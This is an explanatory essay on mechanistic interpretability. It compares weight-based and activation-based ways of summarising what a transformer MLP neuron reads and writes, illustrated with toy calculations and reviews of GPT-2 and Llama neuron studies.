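# Weight-based and activation-based summaries of what a transformer neuron reads and writes

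## What a neuron reads and writes, and five ways to summarise it

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and score every token in their vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each MLP contains several thousand hidden units, called neurons.

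A single neuron measures how strongly one direction is present in the model's internal state, then adds a second direction to that state in proportion to the result. Each direction is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, with no labels to show what they mean.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, have two kinds of evidence about a neuron, its weights and its activations. The weights are fixed numbers learned in training, and a researcher can calculate which tokens and other neurons they align with without running the model. To study activations, the researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records how strongly the neuron responds at every token, and looks for high responses. Both methods usually produce a short list of tokens, neurons or passages, from which researchers guess the neuron's function. Two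 lists for the same neuron can suggest different functions, either because one list is defective or because of something about the neuron itself. Telling which requires knowing what each list measures, because the definitions are less interchangeable than they look.

### The residual stream

Most of this work rests on the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table with one row per vocabulary token. Every attention head (one of several independent units in an attention part) and every neuron then takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Components can't overwrite the stream, so to remove information a component has to add the negative of what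 is already there. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this. After the last layer, a second matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, the final sum can be split back into its parts. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logits as a sum of contributions from the original embedding, each attention head and each MLP. The same reasoning applies between any two components. Multiplying the output weights of an earlier component by the input weights of a later one gives the direct effect of the first on the second, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call this product a virtual weight because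 it is not among the model's stored parameters.

The coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning by themselves, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Rotation preserves the dot product of two vectors, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. This is why the weight-based summaries all take the form of dot products. Neurons lack this rotational symmetry because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, this makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own.

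The more likely case may still be unlikely, because far more neurons use the stream than it has dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons per dimension have already written to the stream and as many have yet to read from it, so they cannot each have a direction to themselves.

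### One neuron

Write x for the residual stream vector at some position, and LN(x) for the same vector after layer norm, a rescaling step that precedes every MLP. Then a standard neuron computes

activation = f( r · LN(x) + b )

and adds

activation × w

to the stream. Here r is the read vector (the neuron's input weights), w is the write vector (its output weights) and b is a bias, a single number that sets how much input the neuron needs before it responds. The quantity inside the brackets is the pre-activation. The activation function f is what makes the neuron nonlinear. The simplest choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. GPT-2, the family of older OpenAI models behind much of the evidence on neurons, uses GELU, a smooth curve close to ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs.

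The MLP's output is the sum of these contributions over its neurons, plus a constant. Ferrando and colleagues relate this to an older description of the MLP as a key-value memory, in which each read vector is a key that detects a pattern and each write vector is the value that the MLP retrieves when the pattern appears. The equations don't tie the key to the value, so a neuron can write something unrelated to what it reads.

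Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no obvious connection. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes each neuron's activation as contributing to multiple features of the computation, which vary with context. Elhage and colleagues struggled to form hypotheses about neurons, except roughly 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The usual explanation is that a model has more features to represent than it has neurons, so features share neurons. Any list for a polysemantic neuron then mixes several features, whether it comes from weights or activations. One response is to train a transcoder, a wider and sparsely active replacement for the MLP whose units are easier to interpret. These units also have read and write vectors, so the definitions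 for neurons apply to them too.

Every formula in this field approximates layer norm. Layer norm subtracts from x the average of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number (the gain) and adds a learned constant. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is fixed and can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division depends on everything in the stream at that position, so the same embedding counts for less where other components have added a lot. Newer models such as Llama 2 use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction and keeps the division.

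### The OpenAI release

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (48 layers of 6,400). They then scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. For comparison, they also built explanations from token lists.

OpenAI's public repository, *Automated interpretability* (2023), has a set of files for each neuron. One contains passages of text with the neuron's activation at every token: the top-activating passages, random samples from several ranges of activation, and a completely random sample. Another lists the tokens with the highest average activation. A third lists the tokens with the most positive and most negative input and output weights, and a fourth lists the most strongly connected neurons in earlier and later layers.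 Anyone could therefore compare five summaries of the same neuron, two from activations and three from weights. OpenAI later built a similar display into its Transformer Debugger. According to *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a neuron's page there shows text examples next to its top input and output tokens and its related neurons.

The repository's README defines the three weight-based quantities using variable names from the GPT-2 code. Let e(t) be the embedding of token t and g a layer-norm gain, which multiplies a vector coordinate by coordinate (⊙). In this notation, the definitions are as follows.

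- Input token weight of t: (e(t) ⊙ g) · r, with g the gain of the layer norm just before the neuron's MLP.
- Output token weight of t: (w ⊙ g) · e(t), with g the gain of the final layer norm, just before the unembedding.
- Connection weight from neuron 1 to neuron 2 in a later layer: (w₁ ⊙ g) · r₂, with g the gain of the layer norm before neuron 2's MLP.

The same e(t) appears in both token formulas because GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning it uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. In a model with separate matrices, the output formula needs the token's unembedding vector instead. Scoring the whole vocabulary against an internal vector in this way is a vocabulary projection. Researchers call it the logit lens when it uses the unembedding matrix.

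Connection weights from earlier neurons describe what is upstream of a neuron, and connection weights to later neurons describe what is downstream. GPT-2 XL has about 46 billion pairs of neurons in different layers (6,400² for each of the 1,128 pairs of layers), and the files keep only the most extreme weights.

The activation-based quantities are measured on a corpus and need no algebra. The average token activation of t is the neuron's mean activation over all occurrences of t. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the result as a lookup table with one number per token and no information about context. Top-activating examples keep the context but discard nearly everything else. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 passages through the model and gave the explainer the 20 on which the neuron activated most. *Circuit Insights* (2025)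 reports that most automated approaches still follow this method.

### What each formula leaves out

An input token weight is the contribution that a token's own embedding makes to the neuron's pre-activation, before the division in layer norm. For a model with one layer, Elhage and colleagues write out the full pre-activation (leaving aside layer norm and biases), and the token's own embedding is only the first term. The other terms come from the attention heads, which add contributions from every earlier token they attend to, passed through each head's weights. The input token weight omits these terms. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) shows that they can be central to what a neuron detects. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where no earlier MLP can interfere, it identifies neurons whose activation depends on interpretable properties of the surrounding text,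 which no single token's embedding contains. One of them distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The paper still uses weights to find these neurons, but it has to model the attention heads as well, with a sample text to calibrate them.

The omission grows deeper in the model because the neuron also reads what all the earlier MLPs have written. The embedding is still in the sum at layer 40, unless something has cancelled it, but it is one of many terms.

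The formula also omits the bias and the activation function. A token can therefore top the list but never activate the neuron, because its weight is too small to overcome the bias. The formula includes the layer-norm gain but not mean subtraction, which shifts each token's weight in proportion to the average coordinate of its embedding. It also ignores token frequency, so a token that almost never occurs in real text can rank first.

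The output token weight is nearly complete for neurons in the last MLP, which are followed only by the final layer norm and the unembedding. As Elhage and colleagues note, their effect on the logits is a linear function of their activation, apart from the layer norm's division. For a neuron in any earlier layer, the weight covers only the direct path. It leaves out later neurons that may read the neuron's output and respond, and attention heads that may carry that output to other positions. The formula also omits the activation, so it describes how the neuron would change the logits if it fired, but not when it fires. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to all logits, so an output weight of 3 means little without the other tokens' weights for comparison.

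A connection weight does not show how often the upstream neuron fires, or whether the downstream neuron is near its threshold at those times. It also leaves out every indirect route between the two, through attention or through neurons in the layers between. Some large connections may have no function at all. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls a connection an interference weight when it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exists because many features have to share few dimensions.

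Average token activation includes nearly everything that the input token weight omits: the effects of attention, earlier layers, biases, the activation function and the division in layer norm. However, it averages out the differences between occurrences of the same token. It also depends on the corpus, and a list of averages doesn't show whether each was taken over three occurrences or three million. Top-activating examples preserve the context of each occurrence, but only for the highest activations.

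Neither of the activation-based summaries measures what the neuron does once it has fired. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word should begin with a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences, and it would fire at the same times in either case. The tokens that follow in the passages are suggestive, but they come from the corpus, not from the neuron. OpenAI also concedes that such explanations describe a correlation without the mechanism behind it, and so may fail on text unlike the corpus. The release has no activation-based counterpart to the output token weight.

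Recorded activations can also be wrong because the model was run incorrectly. In August 2023 OpenAI reported that it had run the GPT-2 models with an optimised version of GELU instead of the original. For GPT-2 Small, the median error in the recorded activations was 0.009 and the 99.9th percentile was 0.17. These errors are small, and the model behaved very similarly under both versions. The weight-based files don't involve the activation function, so the mistake could not affect them.

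### Four tokens and one neuron

A toy model illustrates the differences. It has a three-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of four tokens, tied embeddings and no layer norm. The neuron has the read vector (2, −1, 1), a bias of −1, a ReLU activation and the write vector (0, 3, 0). Attention comes before the MLP and adds (0, 0, 3) to the stream wherever token D occurs and nothing elsewhere.

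| Token | Embedding | Input token weight | Average token activation | Output token weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The input token weight of D is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. From its embedding alone D would give a pre-activation of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which ReLU turns into zero. But attention has made the stream at D (0.6, 0.8, 3), whose dot product with the read vector is 3.4, and after the bias the neuron activates at 2.4. Token A gets no help and activates the neuron at 2 − 1 = 1. (That D has 2.4 in two columns is a coincidence.)

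Ranking the tokens by input token weight gives A, C, D, B. Ranking them by average token activation gives D, then A, with B and C tied at zero. A researcher with only the first list would call this an A neuron, and one with only the second would call it a D neuron. Both lists are correct, because the embedding of D contributes only 0.4, yet the neuron fires hardest on D.

Token C ranks second by weight but never fires the neuron, because its weight of 1 only just cancels the bias. At D, attention adds a vector equal to three times C's embedding, so the neuron detects C-like content there that came from elsewhere in the text. C's rank by weight gives a clue to this that is missing from the average activations.

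The two activation-based summaries can also differ. If attention adds its vector at only one in four occurrences of D, D's average activation drops to 0.6, below A's 1, and A now leads both token lists. But the top-activating examples still all show D, with an activation of 2.4.

On the output side, the neuron promotes B and D. When it fires on D, it adds 2.4 × (0, 3, 0) = (0, 7.2, 0) to the stream. Through the direct path, this raises the logit of B by 7.2 and that of D by 5.76. B is first on the output list but last on the input list, so the neuron reads against B and writes towards it.

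Another neuron, in an earlier layer, writes (1, 0, 0), and its connection weight to the first neuron is 2. If it activates at 0.5 on token C, it raises the first neuron's pre-activation there from 0 to 1, and the first neuron fires. The same activation on token B raises the pre-activation from −2 to −1, so the first neuron does not fire, even though the connection weight is the same.

Suppose the upstream neuron is silent again, and a later layer contains a neuron that reads (0, 1, 0), writes (0, −1, 0), has no bias and uses ReLU. The first neuron's connection weight to this later neuron is 3, so at token D it adds 2.4 × 3 = 7.2 to the later neuron's input. The embedding adds 0.8, so the later neuron reads 8 and subtracts 8 from the second coordinate. If the first neuron had been silent, the later neuron would have read 0.8 and subtracted 0.8. The second coordinate ends at zero either way,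 so the first neuron has changed no logit, even though its output token weight on B is 3.

### Neurons with two read vectors

OpenAI's formulas assume one read vector per neuron. That holds for GPT-2 but not for most current models. Noam Shazeer proposed the alternative in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU, its best-known form. A gated neuron has a gate vector and an input vector, both of which read from the stream, and multiplies the two responses:

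activation = Swish( r_gate · LN(x) ) × ( r_in · LN(x) )

Swish(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)), another smooth variant of ReLU. Google's Gemma models use GELU instead and are otherwise the same. The formula has no bias terms because many of these models don't use them.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the multiplication lets a gated neuron subtract its write vector as well as add it, whereas an ordinary ReLU neuron can only add it. The gated neuron adds the vector when the gate and input responses are both positive, and subtracts it when the gate response is positive and the input response is negative. If the gate response is slightly below zero, Swish is too, and the signs reverse. Flipping the signs of the input and write vectors together leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of an output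 token weight is therefore arbitrary without the input vector, so the tokens that a neuron seems to promote may be ones it suppresses.

In the toy case, we drop the bias, use the old read vector (2, −1, 1) as the gate vector, and add an input vector (1, 0, −1). We also replace Swish with ReLU to keep the arithmetic simple. Token A then gives an activation of 2 × 1 = 2. The embedding of D has a dot product of 0.4 with the gate vector and 0.6 with the input vector, so by itself it would give 0.24, a weak push towards B. With the contribution from attention, the gate response at D is 3.4 and the input response is 0.6 − 3 = −2.4, so the activation is −8.16 and the neuron pushes strongly against B.

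Each of the five summaries must be adjusted as a result. There are two lists of input token weights instead of one, and the activation depends on their product. Upstream connections also double. An average token activation near zero may mean that the neuron is quiet on a token, or that strong positive and strong negative activations have cancelled. Gerstner and Schütze built the GLUScope tool because one list of top-activating examples is no longer enough. They ran a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model over about 20 million tokens and recorded, for every neuron, how often each of the four sign combinations occurred and the 16 strongest examples of each.

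## The case for reading a neuron from its weights

Recorded activations depend on the corpus as well as the neuron, while a neuron's read vector, bias and write vector stay the same whether the model is processing a legal contract, a Python file or a language the researcher can't read. These weights determine the neuron's response to any input, including inputs nobody has thought to try.

Reading a neuron from its weights matters most for rare behaviour. The GLUScope records come from about 20 million tokens. If a neuron matters only in a situation that arises once in a billion tokens, that corpus would contain an expected 0.02 examples, and the neuron's top-activating examples will almost certainly show something else. The weights contain the behaviour even if no one has seen it, though it may be hard to find there.

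An activation-based summary can also depend on the choice of corpus. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues showing that the same neurons can have different activation patterns on different datasets. A list made from weights alone avoids this problem because it doesn't use a corpus.

The weights are enough to fully describe the simplest transformers. Elhage and colleagues start with a model that has no layers. Multiplying its embedding by its unembedding gives a table of scores for every pair of tokens, and such a model can at best approximate how likely each token is to follow another. Part of this table remains in larger models, where it helps with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". Neurons are harder to describe from weights because their activation functions are nonlinear. But once a neuron has fired,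 part of its effect on the output is still linear, and an exact formula describes that part.

### The direct effect on a logit

In the sum that makes up the final residual stream vector x, one neuron's term is activation × w. The final layer norm turns x into

LN(x) = g ⊙ (x − m) / σ + c

where m is the average of x's coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, g is the gain and c is the learned constant. The logit of token t is the dot product of LN(x) with the token's unembedding, u(t).

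Subtracting the average, multiplying by the gain and taking the dot product are all linear, so we can apply them to each term of the sum separately. Only σ depends on the whole sum, and every term shares it. The neuron's term in the logit of t is therefore

direct contribution = activation × [(w ⊙ g) · u(t)] / σ

The quantity in square brackets is the output token weight. So a neuron's direct contribution to a token's logit is its activation times its output token weight, divided by the final layer-norm scale. (If the coordinates of w don't average zero, the exact version subtracts their average from w first.)

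Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4, its output token weights are 3 for "an" and 0.5 for "a", and σ is 10. The neuron then adds 1.2 to the logit of "an" and 0.2 to that of "a". The difference of 1 multiplies the odds of "an" against "a" by e, or about 2.7.

The activation and σ change between positions, but at any one position they are the same for every token in the vocabulary. The output list therefore ranks tokens in the order of the neuron's direct contributions at every position in any text. Only a negative activation, which is possible in gated neurons, changes this order, by reversing it. Activation records don't provide a comparable guarantee.

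The formula divides up a logit that the model has already computed. It doesn't predict exactly what would happen without the neuron, because removing the neuron would change σ and so rescale every other component's share. This rescaling is the main effect of some neurons, such as the "entropy neurons" found in GPT-2, Llama 2 and several other models. They write mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so their direct contributions are tiny, but by changing σ they make the whole distribution over tokens flatter or sharper.

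### Geva and colleagues on what write vectors promote

An exact ranking is of little use if the top tokens have nothing in common. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) provides the classic evidence that they often have something in common. ("Feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP.) The study is now dated, since both of its models are from 2019 and neither has gated neurons. The models are the 12-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, which has 16 layers and a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words.

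Geva and colleagues took the dot product of each write vector with every token's embedding, which gives the output token weight without the layer-norm gain. To check whether the omission mattered, they repeated the projection for GPT-2 after passing each write vector through layer norm. The top-30 token lists with and without layer norm had an average intersection over union of 64.5%, or about 23 shared tokens, compared with almost none for random vectors.

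They then sampled ten write vectors from each layer, 160 in WikiLM and 120 in GPT-2, and gave the top 30 tokens of each to graduate students in natural language processing. The students looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens and labelled each pattern as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs), with a further label for names in WikiLM. They spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each vector. One GPT-2 list contained drinks, coffee, tea and soda, and another had kg, percent, yards and pounds.

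In WikiLM, 55.1% of the top tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. In GPT-2, the shares were 36.7% and 16%. The relative gap in GPT-2 was wider for semantic patterns alone, which covered 24.9% of the real vectors' top tokens and 4% of the random vectors'.

These are percentages of tokens, not neurons, so they don't show what fraction of neurons has a clear function. Nearly two thirds of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no pattern, and the random baseline shows how easily people find four related words among thirty. Geva and colleagues think their figures are too low, because the students saw tokens without context and needed specialised knowledge to recognise some patterns, such as villages in Europe near rivers. That is plausible, but better-informed annotators might also find more patterns in the random lists.

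Splitting the MLP into neurons did help. When the students annotated a whole MLP's output in the same way, only 11.8% of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 19.7% in WikiLM fitted a pattern other than punctuation and very common words.

Using a larger, 24-layer GPT-2, Geva and colleagues examined cases where an MLP moved the model's eventual prediction into first place. For each of the ten neurons contributing most to the layer's output, they scored the effect on that token by multiplying the neuron's activation by the dot product of its output weights and the token's embedding. The highest of the ten scores averaged 8.5 and the lowest −4.9. When an MLP moved a token out of first place, the mean of the ten scores for that token was only 0.1, so it mostly lost its place because other tokens overtook it. In these models, the top of a neuron's list, which shows the tokens it promotes, is therefore a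 better guide to its work than the bottom, which shows the tokens it suppresses.

The students' judgements show that the lists look meaningful. Geva and colleagues also tested whether the lists could be used to control the model. In less than five minutes, they picked ten write vectors from GPT-2 whose top tokens included words like "safe", "thank" and "peaceful". They then held the ten corresponding neurons' activations at 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. The share of continuations that an automatic classifier rated toxic fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model's predictions also got somewhat worse, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 21.7 to 25.3.

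Activating ten vectors sampled at random from those whose token lists the classifier had rated non-toxic lowered the share only to 52.7%, so the large drop wasn't just the result of disturbing ten neurons. Still, holding a neuron's activation at 3 in every context shows what effect its write vector can have, and the neuron may rarely have that effect when the model runs normally.

Their other application was a rule for stopping the computation early once the model's predicted token seemed unlikely to change. In WikiLM, it saved 20% of the computation with 94.1% accuracy. The rule used the most active groups of similar write vectors, not their token lists, so it is weaker support for reading the lists.

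### The "an" neuron

The clearest case of a single neuron with a matching output list came out of a 48-hour hackathon in 2023, where Joseph Miller and Clement Neo asked how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the following word, which the model hasn't produced yet.

GPT-2 Small did not rank "an" first on the prompts they tried, so they moved to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They gave it a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", and it predicted "an" with a probability of 64%. They then applied the logit lens between layers and saw the lead of "an" over "a" jump after the MLP in layer 31 (counting from 0).

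Next they used activation patching, which transplants activations from one run of a model into another. They replaced "apple" with "lemon", so that the model predicted "a". They then ran the new prompt repeatedly, each time restoring one component's activation from the apple run and measuring how much of the original difference between the two logits returned. Restoring the whole layer-31 MLP recovered 49% of the difference. Restoring only neuron 892 in that layer recovered 50%, so restoring the other neurons as well did not help.

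They looked at the neuron's weights only after this. Its write vector had a larger dot product with the embedding of "an" than with that of any other token, and no other neuron in the model had as large a dot product with "an". The other tokens with large dot products included capitalised and unspaced versions of the same word. Like Geva and colleagues, they left out the layer-norm gain. The activations were consistent with the weights. Over about 10 million tokens of varied text, the more strongly the neuron fired, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was.

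Three kinds of evidence therefore agree about this neuron. But researchers found it by patching and used the weights only to confirm what it did, so the case doesn't show that someone with only the weights would have known which of the many extreme dot products to trust.

Miller and Neo also worked in the other direction, choosing a neuron for its high score on "though". It turned out to predict "however" as well, and its activation tracked predictions of "though" much less cleanly. They then looked for neuron-token pairs in which each stood out only for the other. In all five of the best pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with prediction of the token. Five pairs is a small sample, and they said they did not know whether the dot product is a general measure of how far a neuron predicts a token.

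Neo and colleagues began a larger study by using output weights to select neurons. They scored every neuron by the highest dot product between its output weights and any token's embedding, then took the top 40 in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, since the best-scoring neurons cluster near the output. They called these next-token neurons and traced which attention heads activated them. One neuron that promotes "number" received input from one head in phrases about rankings ("peaked at number one") and from another in phrases about identification ("passport number"). The neuron's output weights identify the word common to both uses, which are mixed together in its top-activating examples.

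To test the link, Neo and colleagues ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head had been feeding the neuron than on other prompts. The drops were small, possibly because similar heads took over. They did not ablate the neurons, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of what the neurons do.

Researchers still build methods that start from weights. Recent examples are ROTATE, from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), and WeightLens, from *Circuit Insights*.

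### Features of the data and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues against starting from activations. It claims that studying the inputs and outputs of layers in isolation tends to find features of the activations, which are patterns that help explain their statistics. Researchers want features of the model, which are the quantities its computation uses. The post is mainly about sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into a large set of rarely active features, but its argument also covers looking at individual neurons.

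Its simplest example is a model that takes two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated. In the data, every pair happens to lie on a complicated curve. The activations therefore reflect the curve, and a researcher who studies them may wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Real text contains far more such regularities than a finite model could learn to use.

In another example, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder is trained to keep few features active at once, so it will learn four features, one for each kind of object, instead of the separate colours and shapes that the model uses. That layer's activations alone can't show which description is right, because the difference is in how later layers use them.

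In one example, ten ReLU neurons together approximate x². Each neuron's activation is a bent line in x. The model uses only one weighted combination of the ten, fixed by their output weights, and the other nine independent directions in their activations are by-products. Someone who saw only the activations would have no reason to pick out x². In a realistic layer with tens of thousands of neurons and many overlapping functions, the by-products could look meaningful, because their top-activating examples would relate to some task the model performs.

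All ten neurons in this example write along the same line, so their output weights show that they belong together, which their activations would not. But no single neuron's weights contain x² either, so a separate list for each neuron would miss the function they compute together.

The post suggests remedies such as using activations or gradients from several layers, and decomposing the weights directly, since they contain the model's whole functional structure. It concedes that researchers have a good reason to prefer activations, which have far fewer dimensions than weights.

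On the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, one commenter argued that researchers can test a feature by intervening on it. If changing the feature changes the output in the expected way, the model uses it. The reply was that this gives some evidence but can't distinguish a true feature of the model from a direction that merely lies close to it. Another commenter thought that finding "red square" instead of "red" and "square" was still valuable, and that researchers could recover "red" from the downstream effects of red squares and red circles. The reply in defense of the post was that this already uses information about the model's computation, as the post recommends.

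The hardest objection to answer for anyone who starts from weights is that weights alone don't show what the inputs mean. Even if you know exactly how a classifier separates A from B, you can't judge its safety without knowing what A and B are, and the same weights may be safe on one set of inputs and unsafe on another. Token lists help because people already know what tokens mean, but only for neurons whose weights align with tokens.

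In the discussion, the post's defenders agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which was why the title includes "may be". The examples support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests: activations need to be read together with evidence about how the model uses them, such as evidence from weights or interventions.

### Effects through later layers

The obvious objection to output token weights is that they cover only the direct path and may omit a lot. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for passing information between layers. A neuron that writes into these other dimensions will have output token weights near zero, even if later layers depend on it heavily.

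The gap shows up even in the "an" case. According to the logit lens, the MLP in layer 31 accounted for nearly all of the lead "an" had, yet restoring its activation recovered only 49% of the difference. Miller and Neo weren't sure why, but suggested that the MLP in layer 33 may push "a" back up in the lemon run. Only four layers come after layer 31, so a neuron near the start of the model has far more layers through which it can have indirect effects.

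The weights also contain the indirect routes, as connection weights, but this doesn't help much in practice. If we count only whole MLPs and ignore attention, a route can include or skip each later layer, so four later layers give 16 routes and 47 give about 1.4 × 10¹⁴. Each indirect route also passes through activation functions, so its effect depends on the input and nobody can calculate it from the weights alone.

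The toxicity experiment is better evidence because Geva and colleagues chose their ten neurons from direct token scores but measured the model's final text, which reflects the effects of every later layer. The text changed in the direction expected from the lists. But all ten neurons came from the upper half of the network, so the experiment doesn't show how well the lists work for neurons further from the output.

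## The case for reading a neuron from its activations

A neuron's direct contribution to a logit depends on its activation, which the weights alone don't determine. A neuron in the twentieth layer of GPT-2 XL reads a sum of the token's embedding, the outputs of 20 attention parts and the outputs of 19 MLPs, which contain 121,600 neurons in total. All of these terms except the embedding depend on the surrounding text. Running the model accounts for all of them, as well as the bias and the division in layer norm, and gives the exact activation that the rest of the model uses.

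Running the model on real text also limits the study to inputs that occur. A read vector determines the neuron's response to every possible residual stream vector, but the model produces only some of them. An activation record therefore leaves out tokens that rank high on the input list but never activate the neuron.

Activations are also the final test of any claim about when a neuron fires. Someone who thinks a neuron detects legal language can collect new legal and non-legal texts and check whether the neuron fires on the legal ones and not the others. The same guess made from the weights would need the same test. Activations can still miss rare behaviour, because a corpus may not contain the text that triggers it. A researcher can write passages to fill that gap, but only for situations they think of.

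### Averages, extremes and samples

A neuron has 20 million activations over 20 million tokens, so researchers have to condense them. They can average the activations for each distinct token, keep the passages with the highest activations, or sample passages from the whole range of activations.

Suppose a corpus contains "lemon" and "bank" 1,000 times each. A neuron activates weakly on every "lemon" and strongly on the ten uses of "bank" that mean the side of a river. It does not activate on the other 990 uses of "bank".

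| | "lemon" | "bank" |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.5 every time | 20 on ten occurrences, otherwise 0 |
| Sum over the corpus | 500 | 200 |
| Average token activation | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Highest activation | 0.5 | 20 |

"Lemon" has the highest average activation, so by that ranking this looks like a lemon neuron. The average for "bank" doesn't show that the neuron distinguishes two senses of the word, since a token that always activated it at 0.2 would have the same average. "Bank" would overtake "lemon" only if the river sense made up more than 2.5% of its uses.

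The average is also a poor guide to where the neuron matters. Suppose its output token weight for "water", divided by the layer-norm scale, is 0.1. At each "lemon" the neuron adds 0.05 to the logit of "water", which raises the odds of "water" against an unaffected token by about 5%. At each riverbank it adds 2, which multiplies those odds by about 7.4.

The ten top-activating examples would all be riverbanks, which correctly show the neuron's strongest effects. But they would leave out "lemon", which accounts for 500 of the 700 units of activation in the table. Sampling from the whole range of activations can recover both. If a researcher divides the range from 0 to 20 into four equal bands and draws five passages from each band that isn't empty, the top band supplies riverbanks and the lowest supplies a mixture of lemons and ordinary banks. The researcher still needs to know how many passages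 each band contains, or the rare case will look as common as the usual one. A random sample shows what is typical, but ten random occurrences from the 2,000 would include only 0.05 riverbanks on average.

OpenAI's repository includes all of these summaries for GPT-2 XL. It also links to a document on clusters of neurons "well explained by activation explanation but not by tokens" and to another on neurons sensitive to truncation. The activations of truncation-sensitive neurons presumably change when earlier text is cut off, so a list of single tokens could not describe them.

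What activations show about a neuron also depends on whether the researcher records them before or after the activation function. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron from a model in which most weights are zero. Before GELU, the neuron's average value is −2. Its highest values, between 3.5 and 3.9, fall on speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced", and its lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, fall mostly on "is" and "are". GELU turns −2 into about −0.05 and −7 into practically zero, so the neuron writes almost the same thing for "is" as for an average word. The lowest pre-GELU values therefore show what the read vector points away from, rather than a second, opposite meaning that the neuron writes.

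### Descriptions for every neuron in a Llama model

Nobody can read even 20 passages for each of several hundred thousand neurons, so researchers use language models to do the reading. In October 2024 the research lab Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how the lab adapted the method that Bills and colleagues had used on GPT-2 XL.

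Choi and colleagues combined a large collection of chatbot conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text and cut both into passages of at most 95 tokens. They used a third of the passages to find examples and kept the rest for testing. Llama's neurons are gated and can activate negatively, so they collected the most positive and most negative passages separately. The two sets were often related. One neuron's most negative passages mentioned places in the Pacific Northwest, while its most positive ones included references to the east coast.

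GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then read 10 to 20 of these passages, with the strongly activating tokens marked, and wrote a short description. Its attempts varied widely, and five for one neuron in the last layer scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The worst referred vaguely to technical information and official documentation, and the best listed word fragments containing "ab", such as "stab" and "CAB". Choi and colleagues therefore took the best of 50 attempts for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these descriptions. They then drew 25 attempts from the fine-tuned model for each end of every neuron and kept the best.

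To score the attempts automatically and choose the best, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read a description and predict the neuron's activation at every token of a new passage, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations over 25 held-out passages, the 20 strongest available and five random ones. The project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

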